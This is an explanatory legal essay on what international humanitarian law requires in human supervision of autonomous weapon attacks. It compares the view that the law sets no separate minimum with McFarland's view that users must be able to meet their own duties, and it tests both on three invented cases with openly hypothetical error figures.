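# How much human intervention international humanitarian law requires in autonomous attacks

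## Autonomous attacks and the rules that govern them

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Its main rules on attacks come from a 1977 treaty written for human attackers. No rule in the treaty specifies how much a person must be able to see, decide or stop while an autonomous weapon is operating. Lawyers and governments have had to infer a minimum from the general rules, and they have reached quite different conclusions.

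The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. To engage a target is to apply force to it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduced the definition when the department revised its directive on these weapons. The directive expressly includes weapons with a supervising operator, so a gun that selects and engages targets itself is still an autonomous weapon when a sailor at the console is ready to stop it.

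The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL, starts from nearly the same place. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that first appeared in October 2025, leaves out weapons that merely steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also leaves out software that only advises commanders. Artificial intelligence is no part of the test: a landmine, which detects a footstep or a vehicle and explodes, counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. (The Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses these weapons under a UN arms treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had a characterisation of its own in draft in 2026.)

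### From activation to strike

A person activates the weapon by launching it or switching it into a mode in which it can find and hit targets without human help. Depending on the design, its sensors then detect heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. Software, or a simple fuse in a crude device, compares the readings with a target profile, which is a general description of the kind of thing the user wants to hit. A profile might combine the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle with its usual speed and direction of travel. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes, and some weapons then keep looking for the next match.

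The person who activates the weapon chooses a description of the target, an area and a period of time, but not the specific object to be struck. The ICRC bases most of its legal analysis on the point that users will probably not know what in particular will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. When a gunner fires at a tank, by contrast, the gunner or an observer has picked out that tank.

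An autonomous attack can go wrong because the sensor misreads what is in front of it, the software fails or the shot misses. Enemies will try to cause these errors with decoys, false signals and hacking, which makes a weapon less reliable in war than in peacetime. But a badly drawn target profile can cause harm even when every component works. For example, a weapon set to look for the outline of a lorry will detect civilian lorries as well as military ones.

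### Approval, veto or no supervision

Human involvement after launch can vary. Under approval, the weapon strikes only if someone consents. Under supervision with a veto, it strikes unless someone stops it. Without supervision, nobody can do either, perhaps because the weapon has no radio link. Approval and veto systems can show the operator the same picture and the same two buttons, but if the operator is distracted, overloaded or unsure and does nothing, the strike is prevented under approval and goes ahead under a veto.

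*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, roughly matches the Pentagon's terms to those academics use. "Semi-autonomous" weapons correspond to a human "in the loop", who approves attacks. "Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons correspond to a human "on the loop", who can veto them. The term "autonomous" on its own then refers to weapons that run with no operator involved.

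A weapon that cannot fire without approval falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon and matters to the legal argument mainly as a point of comparison. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm than the labels suggest. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

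The level of human involvement also depends on how an armed force chooses to operate a weapon, as well as on its design. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator "on the loop". Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator must still make the final decision on each target.

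American policy does not require a human to approve attacks, although officials and commentators often assume that it does. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's directive contains no "human in the loop" requirement. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase with no formal definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right level depends on the setting. A White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The directive is one government's policy, which that government can change, and it does not determine what the law requires.

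### Direct control and wider control

Much of the disagreement over "control" comes from using the word for two things, which the legal scholar Tim McFarland separates in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022). Direct control is what a person does to operate a weapon: assessing a possible target, aiming, and pulling the trigger. Wider control is everything else that a state and its armed forces do to keep violence within the law, including reviewing the legality of weapons before they enter service, training personnel, setting objectives and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may open fire), and vetting targets.

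The dispute about autonomous weapons concerns direct control. A navy that installs an automatic gun hands over the assessing, aiming and firing, but it keeps a wider kind of control because it still trains its crews, writes rules of engagement and has lawyers. McFarland therefore keeps the term "human intervention" for direct action on a weapon in operation, meaning that a person receives information about what the weapon is doing and can step in to change it. Hardly anyone in the debate proposes to do without wider control, and much of the disagreement is about how far good wider control can make up for the loss of direct control.

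### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. They apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition covers even the use of a ship's gun to shoot down a missile heading for the ship. Lawyers disagree on whether a weapon that strikes five times after one activation has carried out five attacks or one, and on when such an attack begins.

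The rule of distinction obliges the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar contributes by its nature and will generally continue to do so. A hotel contributes only while troops are staying there, and a requisitioned civilian lorry only while it is carrying soldiers. When in doubt about a person, or about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker must presume civilian status. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless.

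The principle of distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A state can therefore break the rule without wishing to harm civilians, if it uses a weapon in a place where the weapon cannot distinguish military objectives from civilians or civilian objects.

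An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker may expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the test concerns expected harm and advantage, an attacker does not break the rule merely because the result was worse than anyone could have foreseen. There is no formula for weighing harm against advantage, and both vary with place and time. For example, a street that is empty at dawn may be full at noon, and destroying a radar may be far more useful before an air raid than after it.

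Article 57 requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters did not specify who must cancel or suspend it, though the natural reading is that this duty also falls on those who plan or decide upon the attack. The attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

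The Protocol's requirements depend heavily on the word "feasible", which it does not define. The accepted meaning comes from later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons, which describe feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition leaves room for argument about autonomous weapons. An operator cannot practicably recall a munition that has no data link, so failing to recall it is not wrong if the test covers only what was possible with that munition. But the ICRC thinks the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use a different weapon that allows someone to intervene, if doing so is practicable and would reduce harm to civilians.

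Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider its normal or expected use, so they can reject a weapon that nobody could use lawfully and set limits on another, but they cannot know what will be present during a particular attack. According to the ICRC, a modification that changes how the weapon functions calls for a new review, and that would include a change in target selection caused by machine learning.

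The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. *Command Responsibility* (2021), citing the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, reports that the country nevertheless supports many of the provisions because they match long-standing American practice or rest on customary law. Customary law grows out of the general practice of states, when they follow that practice as a legal duty, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in customary law alongside the Protocol, and the customary versions apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The ICRC's position paper cites numbered rules of customary law alongside the Protocol's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The paper takes a more cautious position on weapons reviews, placing the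 Article 36 duty on parties to the Protocol and describing reviews as critical for other states too.

IHL does not specify a required level of human intervention. McFarland finds no reference to autonomous weapons in any IHL treaty or in custom, and very few references to any particular way of controlling a weapon. Some phrases in the rules do seem to assume that a human is involved, such as those in which someone plans, decides or verifies, or in which something "becomes apparent", presumably to a person in a position to notice. These phrases can be read as a requirement that a person be watching or as a description of how people fought in 1977, and it is not possible to tell from the text alone which reading is correct.

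### Three invented cases

The three hypothetical cases below, each involving weapons similar to real ones, make the differences between the views easier to see. They start with ordinary practice and move away from it. According to the ICRC, armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene in real time.

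Case A is a ship's close-in gun. The crew of a warship in the open sea expects a missile attack and switches the gun to automatic mode for ten minutes. The gun's radar tracks fast incoming objects, and the gun fires at any that fit its target profile. An operator watches and can hold fire. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* and other legal writing mention the Phalanx, a real gun of this type. A missile in flight is clearly a military objective, and the obvious danger is that an aircraft will match the profile. The Protocol's section on protecting civilians covers fighting at sea chiefly where it may affect people or objects on land. Far from shore, the applicable rules come more from the law of naval warfare and custom, together with a short clause in Article 57 that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses at sea and in the air.

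Case B is an anti-radar loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles until it detects the emissions of an enemy air-defence radar, then dives on the source. Its user releases it to search 400 square kilometres for two hours. It has no data link, so after release nobody can see what it detects or call it off. The nearest real system is Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and detects and destroys radar emitters. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. The target in case B is as plainly military as the missile in case A, but a mobile radar can park beside an occupied building ninety minutes after release, and the signal the munition follows carries no information about the people inside.

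Case C is the hardest of the three, even though it has a human supervisor. Thirty drones search for military lorries near a town for forty minutes, and each strike goes ahead unless the one person supervising them all vetoes it. That person has to oversee a combined twenty hours of flight. Anduril already advertises a similar arrangement, "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator", although its Altius drones reportedly wait for approval and the drones in case C do not. Lorries are also much less suitable for a target profile than missiles or radars. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, when similar-looking trucks may be carrying civilians out of the fighting. Near a town, the supervisor in case C would have to spot that difference for every drone before it strikes.

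## The view that the law sets no separate minimum

Some lawyers read the treaties' silence on human intervention to mean that the law requires no minimum amount of it. In their view, IHL limits what armed forces may attack, which weapons they may use and how much harm they may cause to civilians, but leaves them to work out how to stay within those limits. If a weapon can stay within them in a given place with nobody watching it, its user has broken no rule. Jensen (2020) makes this claim in the title of *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*. States also do not appear close to creating a customary rule. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* found a complete lack of consensus in the UN talks on whether human control is required.

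The classic statement of this view is Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), a response to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons the year before.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons could not follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this confuses the rules about weapons with the rules about their use. Biological weapons are illegal even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully, such as by shooting a prisoner. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if it causes needless suffering, cannot be aimed at a military target, or has effects that cannot be contained. Autonomy alone does not establish any of these conditions; a bullet, for example, makes the same wound whether a person or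 a computer chose the target.

Their main example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful. The missile itself was still lawful because it could hit troops in open desert or a very large base. By the same reasoning, even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian has lawful uses, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes.

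Intended use matters, though. Schmitt and Thurnher would call a weapon indiscriminate in itself if it were built to attack people in cities but could not tell fighters from civilians.

These arguments are persuasive against the claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful as a class, though one supporting point is wrong. In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but Israel's Harpy was already about twenty years old. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), make a stronger case by citing the Harpy as a weapon that forces already use lawfully. But showing that a weapon has some lawful uses does not show that a person may leave it unsupervised while it operates, which requires a further argument about where the human decision lies.

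### The decision to deploy

Schmitt and Thurnher concede that software is unlikely to make good proportionality judgements in the foreseeable future, but they argue that it does not have to, because a person can make those judgements in advance.

Before launch, someone decides how much expected civilian harm would be acceptable for a given kind of target at this stage of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. When the weapon finds a tank, it estimates the likely civilian harm based on the blast, the surrounding buildings and the chance that people are inside them. American planners already use a standard procedure to make similar estimates. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the weapon holds fire or refers the decision to an operator. A similar threshold can limit how much doubt about what the target is would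 be acceptable. Some weapons would let the commander adjust these limits before launch or by radio during the mission. If the limits are fixed and too permissive for the current fighting, the commander must not use the weapon.

On this account the thresholds work like rules of engagement, and the legal judgement stays with the officer who orders the weapon into battle. Schmitt and Thurnher call that order the "decisive juncture". The officer has to know how much of the activity in the area the weapon can assess, how accurately it does so and how fast the area is changing. The legal test is then whether the decision was reasonable. Responsibility lies with the people who make the decision, so an operator who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does the commander who ordered it.

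The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the UN expert group, makes much the same argument. It starts from the premise that the rules impose duties on combatants, not machines. It then considers a commander who activates a weapon against targets not yet known, such as rockets that might be fired later. The commander respects distinction by aiming only at potential military objectives and using a weapon reliable enough to hit little else. To respect proportionality, the commander weighs the risk to civilians from activating the weapon against the expected military advantage.

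The paper compares this with anti-tank mines laid across a mountain pass, which are probably the best precedent for the view. Nobody chooses which tank sets off a mine. Yet states have written detailed restrictions on mines, which would have been odd if the general rules already required a person to be involved in each explosion. Critics can draw the opposite lesson, since many states went on to ban anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch (2019) answered the common claim that existing law is adequate by noting that states have often seen a need for new law on weapons. That is a reason to write a treaty, but a person could accept it and still think that present law contains no fixed minimum.

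### Limits on place, time and choice of weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher accept restrictions that would rule out many autonomous attacks. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians may be used only where there are none, so its range, endurance or programming must confine it to such areas. It arguably needs a time limit too, because few areas stay free of civilians indefinitely.

Time also matters because it affects how current the commander's information is. In an ordinary attack, people can sometimes reassess the target until just before impact. With an autonomous weapon, the last chance usually comes when someone last sets its parameters. The longer the gap between that point and the strike, the more likely the attack is to have results the commander did not foresee. For example, a commander may have studied when people come and go in a district, and those habits may have changed by the time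 the weapon strikes. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable as this gap grows. They give no figure in hours, and one would probably be hard to set.

The attacker must also use every sensor that would help identify the target. If a scout drone could first narrow down where the enemy is, and the attacker can spare it without undue risk, the attacker must send it.

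The most demanding restriction concerns the choice of weapon. Using an autonomous weapon is illegal if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator. An army that owns one munition with a data link and another without therefore needs a reason to choose the second whenever the link would spare civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that the rule is elastic, and it covers only weapons that are readily available, so it does not require an army to use a linked munition it never bought.

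### Would a fixed minimum make compliance worse?

If an autonomous weapon sometimes identifies targets better than people do, requiring a person in every strike will sometimes lead to civilian deaths that the weapon would have avoided. Schmitt and Thurnher make this point about a ban, under which a commander could lawfully use a cruder weapon while the more discriminating one went unused. Cherry and Johnson likewise expect autonomy to reduce misidentification and improve the detection of bystanders. According to Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025), supporters of these weapons hope they will reduce civilian harm and suffering generally. In its 2019 paper, the United States goes further and argues that a system able to pick out enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. Using it might then be a precaution that the law requires. The comparison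 is fair, but minefields and artillery are a low standard for how well a weapon should discriminate.

Schmitt and Thurnher's evidence includes two incidents that show a person in the loop is no guarantee against mistaken attacks. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These incidents are much weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. A climbing aircraft is not necessarily civilian, and nobody knows how an automatic system would have classified that radar contact. The incidents also can't show how often people fail, because they were chosen as examples of human failure.

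The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), another working paper, gives examples of helpful technology. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. A missile then under development was meant to put a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target. These gains are real or promising, but a person had already chosen the bridge, and the guidance only helped the bombs reach it. The paper's sensor-fuzed bomb is closer to the disputed question because it releases small munitions that search for armoured vehicles on their own. The paper does not report how often they pick the wrong vehicle. It also describes land-based guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, which gives soldiers time to think before they fire back. That benefit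 is plausible and arises in a setting much like case A.

Cherry and Johnson add no data. The evidence is therefore good for precise guidance, fair for defence against projectiles, and almost non-existent for choosing targets among civilians. It lacks a trial that compares the number of wrong strikes by people and machines using the same sensors in the same surroundings. The 2019 American paper identifies the right measure, the machine's rate of false positives compared with a person's, but gives no rates.

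A rate from a test range would not be enough anyway, because the mix of objects in the area matters as much. A weapon might recognise 90 per cent of military lorries and mistake 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones. In an area with 20 military lorries and no others, it would strike 18 and make no mistakes. With the same software, in an area that also had 500 civilian lorries on the roads, it would strike 18 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, so more than a third of its strikes would be wrong.

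Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the assumption that these weapons can never comply with IHL because machines lack human understanding. Bo (2025) replied by arguing against comparing humans with autonomous weapons at all, including by their errors. That comparison is questionable because people program and launch autonomous weapons. The useful comparison is between the same weapon with and without someone who can intervene.

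Seen that way, the compliance argument is a weaker objection to a human minimum than its supporters suppose. An accurate weapon can still be subject to a human veto. The veto leaves civilians worse off only if supervisors stop good strikes, or if the need for a communications link prevents the better weapon from being used. Schmitt and Thurnher object that enemies can jam such links, combat may move too fast for people, and crews are scarce (by one estimate a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people). But these problems mostly reduce military effectiveness. The compliance argument works well against a total ban, or against requiring approval for each shot in missile defence, but it has much less force against a rule that someone keep a veto wherever a link is practicable.

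### When circumstances change after launch

The legal scholar Marco Sassóli thinks the most serious IHL argument against weapons that stay fully autonomous for considerable periods is that military advantage changes. He doubts that they could apply the proportionality rule unless someone constantly updated them. The American military lawyer Ford also addresses this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), while holding that the law sets no separate minimum and that the existing rules are sufficient for most autonomous weapons.

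Ford imagines three enemy battalions of 58 tanks each, with autonomous weapons assigned to each battalion. As the weapons destroy tanks in one battalion, each surviving tank in the others becomes a more valuable target, and the values stored in the weapons' memories go out of date. The error is safe in this example, because a weapon that undervalues its target holds fire too often. It is dangerous when a target loses value during the fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher note that destroying a command post is worth less once the enemy is in disarray, so five civilian deaths that were acceptable early in a war may be excessive near its end. Civilians can also arrive in the target area, which raises the expected harm.

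Ford thinks updates need not be constant, because the value of some targets, such as a headquarters, hardly changes during a battle. For other targets, he proposes weapons that detect changes in the target's value themselves, short or narrow missions (such as destroying five tanks and returning), updates from operators, or an operator who keeps control. A weapon that operators cannot contact after launch can therefore be lawful if its mission is short or narrow enough.

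He is stricter about the duty of constant care. A commander may not take care at launch and then ignore the weapon while it loiters for months. If a missile has a video feed and can abort, the operator must watch the feed and abort when the balance of harm and advantage changes significantly. Cherry and Johnson agree that the commander's duty lasts throughout the mission, and that approval of a strike is valid only while the strike remains proportionate, up to the attack.

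These duties are less clear when there is no communications link to the weapon. Ford cites Britain's statement on ratifying Additional Protocol I, which says the duty to cancel applies only to those with the authority and "practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, the commander is responsible for changes that were foreseeable at launch, but nobody is responsible for changes that were not.

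This has an awkward result, because an army that installs a link takes on a duty that an army without one avoids. Supporters of the view can answer that the rule on choice of weapon removes much of this difference. They can also point out that nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, and that some cruise missiles fly up to 2,000 miles. But a cruise missile normally flies to a place that somebody has examined, whereas a weapon searching a wide area may strike anywhere in it. The comparison gets weaker as the search covers a larger area and lasts longer.

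### The minimum that other rules imply

This view still implies a minimum of human involvement, and a fairly substantial one before activation. Someone has to understand the weapon, know the area, set limits on place and time, and judge the expected harm. Ford adds that operators need adequate skill and an interface that lets them really control the weapon. Someone also needs evidence that the weapon works in conditions like those of the attack. In Ford's example, software that has learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in woodland may fail to recognise one in a desert.

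The human involvement required after activation ranges from continuous monitoring to none, depending on how quickly the area is changing and what the equipment allows.

Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons whom Cherry and Johnson discuss, notes that the duty to take all feasible precautions could mean keeping a human in or on the loop whenever possible. Cherry and Johnson object that one could say the same of any weapon that extra safeguards would improve. This objection is weak because the law does require attackers to take all feasible precautions with any weapon. A better argument would be that a communications link to a human operator is not feasible if it exposes the weapon or slows it so much that the attack would fail. But where a link would protect civilians with little military disadvantage, it is difficult to see how Cherry and Johnson can reject Scharre's reading.

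The implied minimum may also shrink if weapons can assess precautions themselves. Ford, like Cherry and Johnson, sees no legal objection to such a weapon, provided the commander is reasonably certain it can do this. The standard of care is imprecise. The United States would measure a combatant's care by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. There is little practice to consult for a new kind of weapon, and the forces that use the weapon will create that practice.

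### The three cases

Case A, the ship's gun, is easy to resolve under this view because the targets are missiles, the sea is open and the gun runs for ten minutes. The operator is a precaution and, under Ford's reasoning, must keep watching because he or she can hold fire. Under the 2019 American paper, the ship would also warn civilian air traffic where warnings could help. If the console failed, the captain could still leave the gun on, as long as there was good reason to expect no other aircraft.

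In case B, the anti-radar munition is not unlawful merely because it lacks a data link. The lawfulness of the launch depends on where the munition searches and for how long, here 400 square kilometres for two hours. The launch is lawful over empty desert, but over a district with villages the commander has to allow for the possibility that a mobile radar will stop beside houses. The commander may then have to shrink the area, shorten the search or choose another weapon. Releasing this munition was illegal if one with a link was available and would have worked as well with less risk to civilians. But if the launch was reasonable and the radar parks beside an occupied building ninety minutes later, the deaths there are not a violation.

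On this view, the attack in Case C would probably be unlawful, despite its human supervisor. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a road carrying both military and civilian traffic, where a weapon unable to tell them apart would be unlawful. Cherry and Johnson wrote in 2020 that the technology could not distinguish a civilian truck from the same truck in military use. Better image recognition would help only where the difference is visible to a drone. The supervisor helps make the attack lawful only to the extent that the vetoes would prevent wrong strikes. If tests showed that the drones alone made very few mistakes on roads like these, the attack would be lawful without a supervisor, unless adding one was feasible and would spare civilians.

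## The view that users must be able to meet their own duties

Tim McFarland agrees that neither treaty nor custom sets a level of human intervention, but he still finds a minimum in existing law. He reasons that IHL places its duties on people, who cannot perform them without the practical means to do so. Anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must therefore be able to intervene enough to do what the law already requires of them. The amount of intervention needed depends on the operation.

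### From legal duties to practical ability

The argument starts with the wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". McFarland reads the duty of constant care as also binding those who carry out the attack. These duties stay with the people responsible for the weapon even when a control system takes over the aiming and firing.

On this view, the people responsible for an attack must keep "the practical ability to meet their legal obligations". For example, an officer must cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is a school bus, but cannot do so if nobody can see what the weapon is approaching. McFarland concludes that armed forces must give responsible people the means to keep the weapon's behaviour within the limits of IHL.

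In his account, these means are information and influence. The user needs enough information about the attack, what the weapon is doing and how it is interacting with its targets and surroundings. The user also needs enough power to change the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change, for example by stopping it, narrowing its search area or recalling it. Neither is much use without the other. If a drone strikes twenty seconds after finding a target and an abort command takes a minute to reach it, even a supervisor with a perfect video feed cannot stop the strike. If the abort command works instantly but the supervisor cannot see what is happening, they have to guess whether to use it.

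Schmitt and Thurnher ask whether the decision to deploy was reasonable given what the commander knew at the time. McFarland's test also covers what people can find out and do after deployment. The two tests will often give the same result, because a commander who expects to lose contact with a weapon must allow for that before launch. They are more likely to give different results when the commander could have kept contact but chose a weapon that didn't allow it.

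The minimum human intervention depends on the setting and the person's role. According to the ICRC's technical report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, more complex tasks and environments require more direct human control. A planner needs test results and recent reconnaissance, while an operator needs current information about the situation. How often the operator must check again depends partly on how many strikes count as one attack. Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) proposes deciding this by how close together the strikes are in time and place.

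Some lawyers think this asks too little. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), the law lecturer Elliot Winter calls McFarland's position permissive and places it outside mainstream scholarly and diplomatic opinion. Winter prefers supervision throughout the operation and the ability to intervene. He quotes McFarland's remark that autonomous weapons may greatly reduce the need for direct intervention. McFarland's fuller wording, in the summary of his own article, is that they may reduce "the need for, or the possibility of," intervention. He treats the reduced possibility of intervening as a difficulty, and the rest of his argument is about how to deal with it. His view is permissive about the form of human involvement, but it can require a lot of involvement when an operation is dangerous to civilians.

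### Treating intervention as risk management

This view requires enough human intervention for users to meet their own duties, but "enough" is hard to measure. McFarland observes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, although armed forces use mines and some missiles that nobody can steer or recall. Autonomous weapons are hard to compare with these because a weapon that responds to its surroundings may need less intervention than a mine does.

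He proposes to treat the requirement as risk management. A soldier with a rifle complies with the law mainly by identifying the target, aiming, and holding fire when in doubt. With an autonomous weapon, the control system performs some of these tasks. The responsible person's task is then to watch for and respond to developments that would "unacceptably increase the risk of violations of IHL".

An officer supervising drones that search for tanks in open country, for example, need not examine every tank, but should watch the weather, the quality of the sensor data and any movement of refugees towards the search area. If two of the first five targets the drones identify turn out to be farm machinery, the officer should suspend the search. This is less work than approving each strike, but much more than checking the plan before launch.

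One objection, not taken from the literature, is that framing the duty in terms of risk changes it. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and verifying is something a person does. A commander who checks nothing but whose weapon happens to make very few mistakes has run a low risk without verifying anything. McFarland could reply that checking the weapon's reliability and the surroundings is how a person verifies targets when a machine selects them. This reply seems right for missiles used over the open sea, where almost everything that fits the target profile is a lawful target. It is much less convincing for attacks on lorries, whose status depends on who is using them that day.

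### Risks particular to autonomous weapons

Many of the risks, such as bad intelligence or civilians arriving unexpectedly, also arise with manual weapons. McFarland names three that apply especially to autonomous weapons. The first is the behaviour of complex control software, which can meet far more combinations of readings than anyone can test. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine learning can improve a weapon's performance and also make it harder to predict. Testing before the operation is the user's main protection, because a supervisor may be unable to see a software fault until the weapon does something odd.

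Automated systems also tend to fail in conditions their developers did not plan for. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) gives the example of a ground robot whose software reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the sensor readings fit what the software has learned. In fog, the software might read every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard wheels, but the display would still show 95 per cent. A supervisor who sees only that number lacks the information McFarland's standard requires, and would need information from a source independent of the software, such as a weather report or a second type of sensor.

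The remaining danger is "runaway failure", in which a weapon keeps making the same error because nobody can intervene. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the American think tank CNAS, says this risk makes such weapons different in kind from those with a human in the loop, because a failure that leads to wrong targets could do far more damage. Blanchard and colleagues also warn of a chain of unintended strikes. Thirty drones running the same software can each misidentify a vehicle in the same way, whereas a gunner may notice the mistake after one shot.

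The size of a runaway failure depends on how much the weapon can still destroy before it runs out of ammunition, fuel or time. The anti-radar munition in case B has only one warhead, which limits such a failure, but it has no data link, so nobody can respond if the target's surroundings change. The swarm in case C could make many wrong strikes in a few minutes.

### A worked assessment of case C

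Blanchard and colleagues divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, four factors they adapt from reports on climate change. In case C, the hazard is thirty armed drones and a target profile that civilian lorries can match. Everyone on or near the roads around the town is exposed. Vulnerability is high if people are fleeing by lorry and have no other way out. The response is the supervisor's veto, the forty-minute limit and any boundary the commander has set around the search area.

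In the earlier example, recognition software that mistook 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones made 28 matches on busy roads in forty minutes, or one every 86 seconds on average. A careful person might manage that pace, but lorries travel in convoys, so the matches will come in bunches. If six drones match vehicles in the same convoy and strike twenty seconds later, the supervisor has about three seconds to check each match.

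The table below shows the chance that at least one civilian lorry is struck. It assumes that errors are independent, that every match that is not vetoed leads to a strike and, in the last column, that the supervisor stops four out of five wrong strikes. All these figures are invented.

| Civilian lorries in the area | Chance of a wrong strike with no veto | Chance if the supervisor stops four in five |
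|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 87% |

The veto helps greatly on quiet roads but little on busy ones. Fog or an unfamiliar model of lorry would affect all the drones at once, so real errors would not be independent. Several wrong strikes together are therefore more likely than calculated, and they would come when the supervisor was busiest.

Blanchard and colleagues offer a grid for turning such figures into a decision, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. They present it as a starting point and acknowledge that critics have faulted grids of this kind. Their own grid illustrates the problem. If striking a lorry full of civilians counts as "serious" harm, the second-highest of five levels, the grid rates an 18 per cent chance of it as "negligible", a rating that few commanders and probably no court would accept.

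In the grid, a low probability can also count as one band higher if it rests on weak evidence. If the 2 per cent error rate comes from tests in open country with different vehicles, the same 18 per cent chance moves from "negligible" to "high", so an opinion about the quality of the testing changes the result more than any fact about the town.

The assessment is more useful for showing the commander what to change, such as sending six drones instead of thirty, programming them to wait when more than one match is pending, or excluding the road that people are using to leave. Each change gives the supervisor more time or leaves fewer civilians exposed. Without such changes, the supervisor cannot realistically meet the legal duty to stop wrong strikes on a busy road, so the attack fails McFarland's test.

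### Who decides what risk is acceptable

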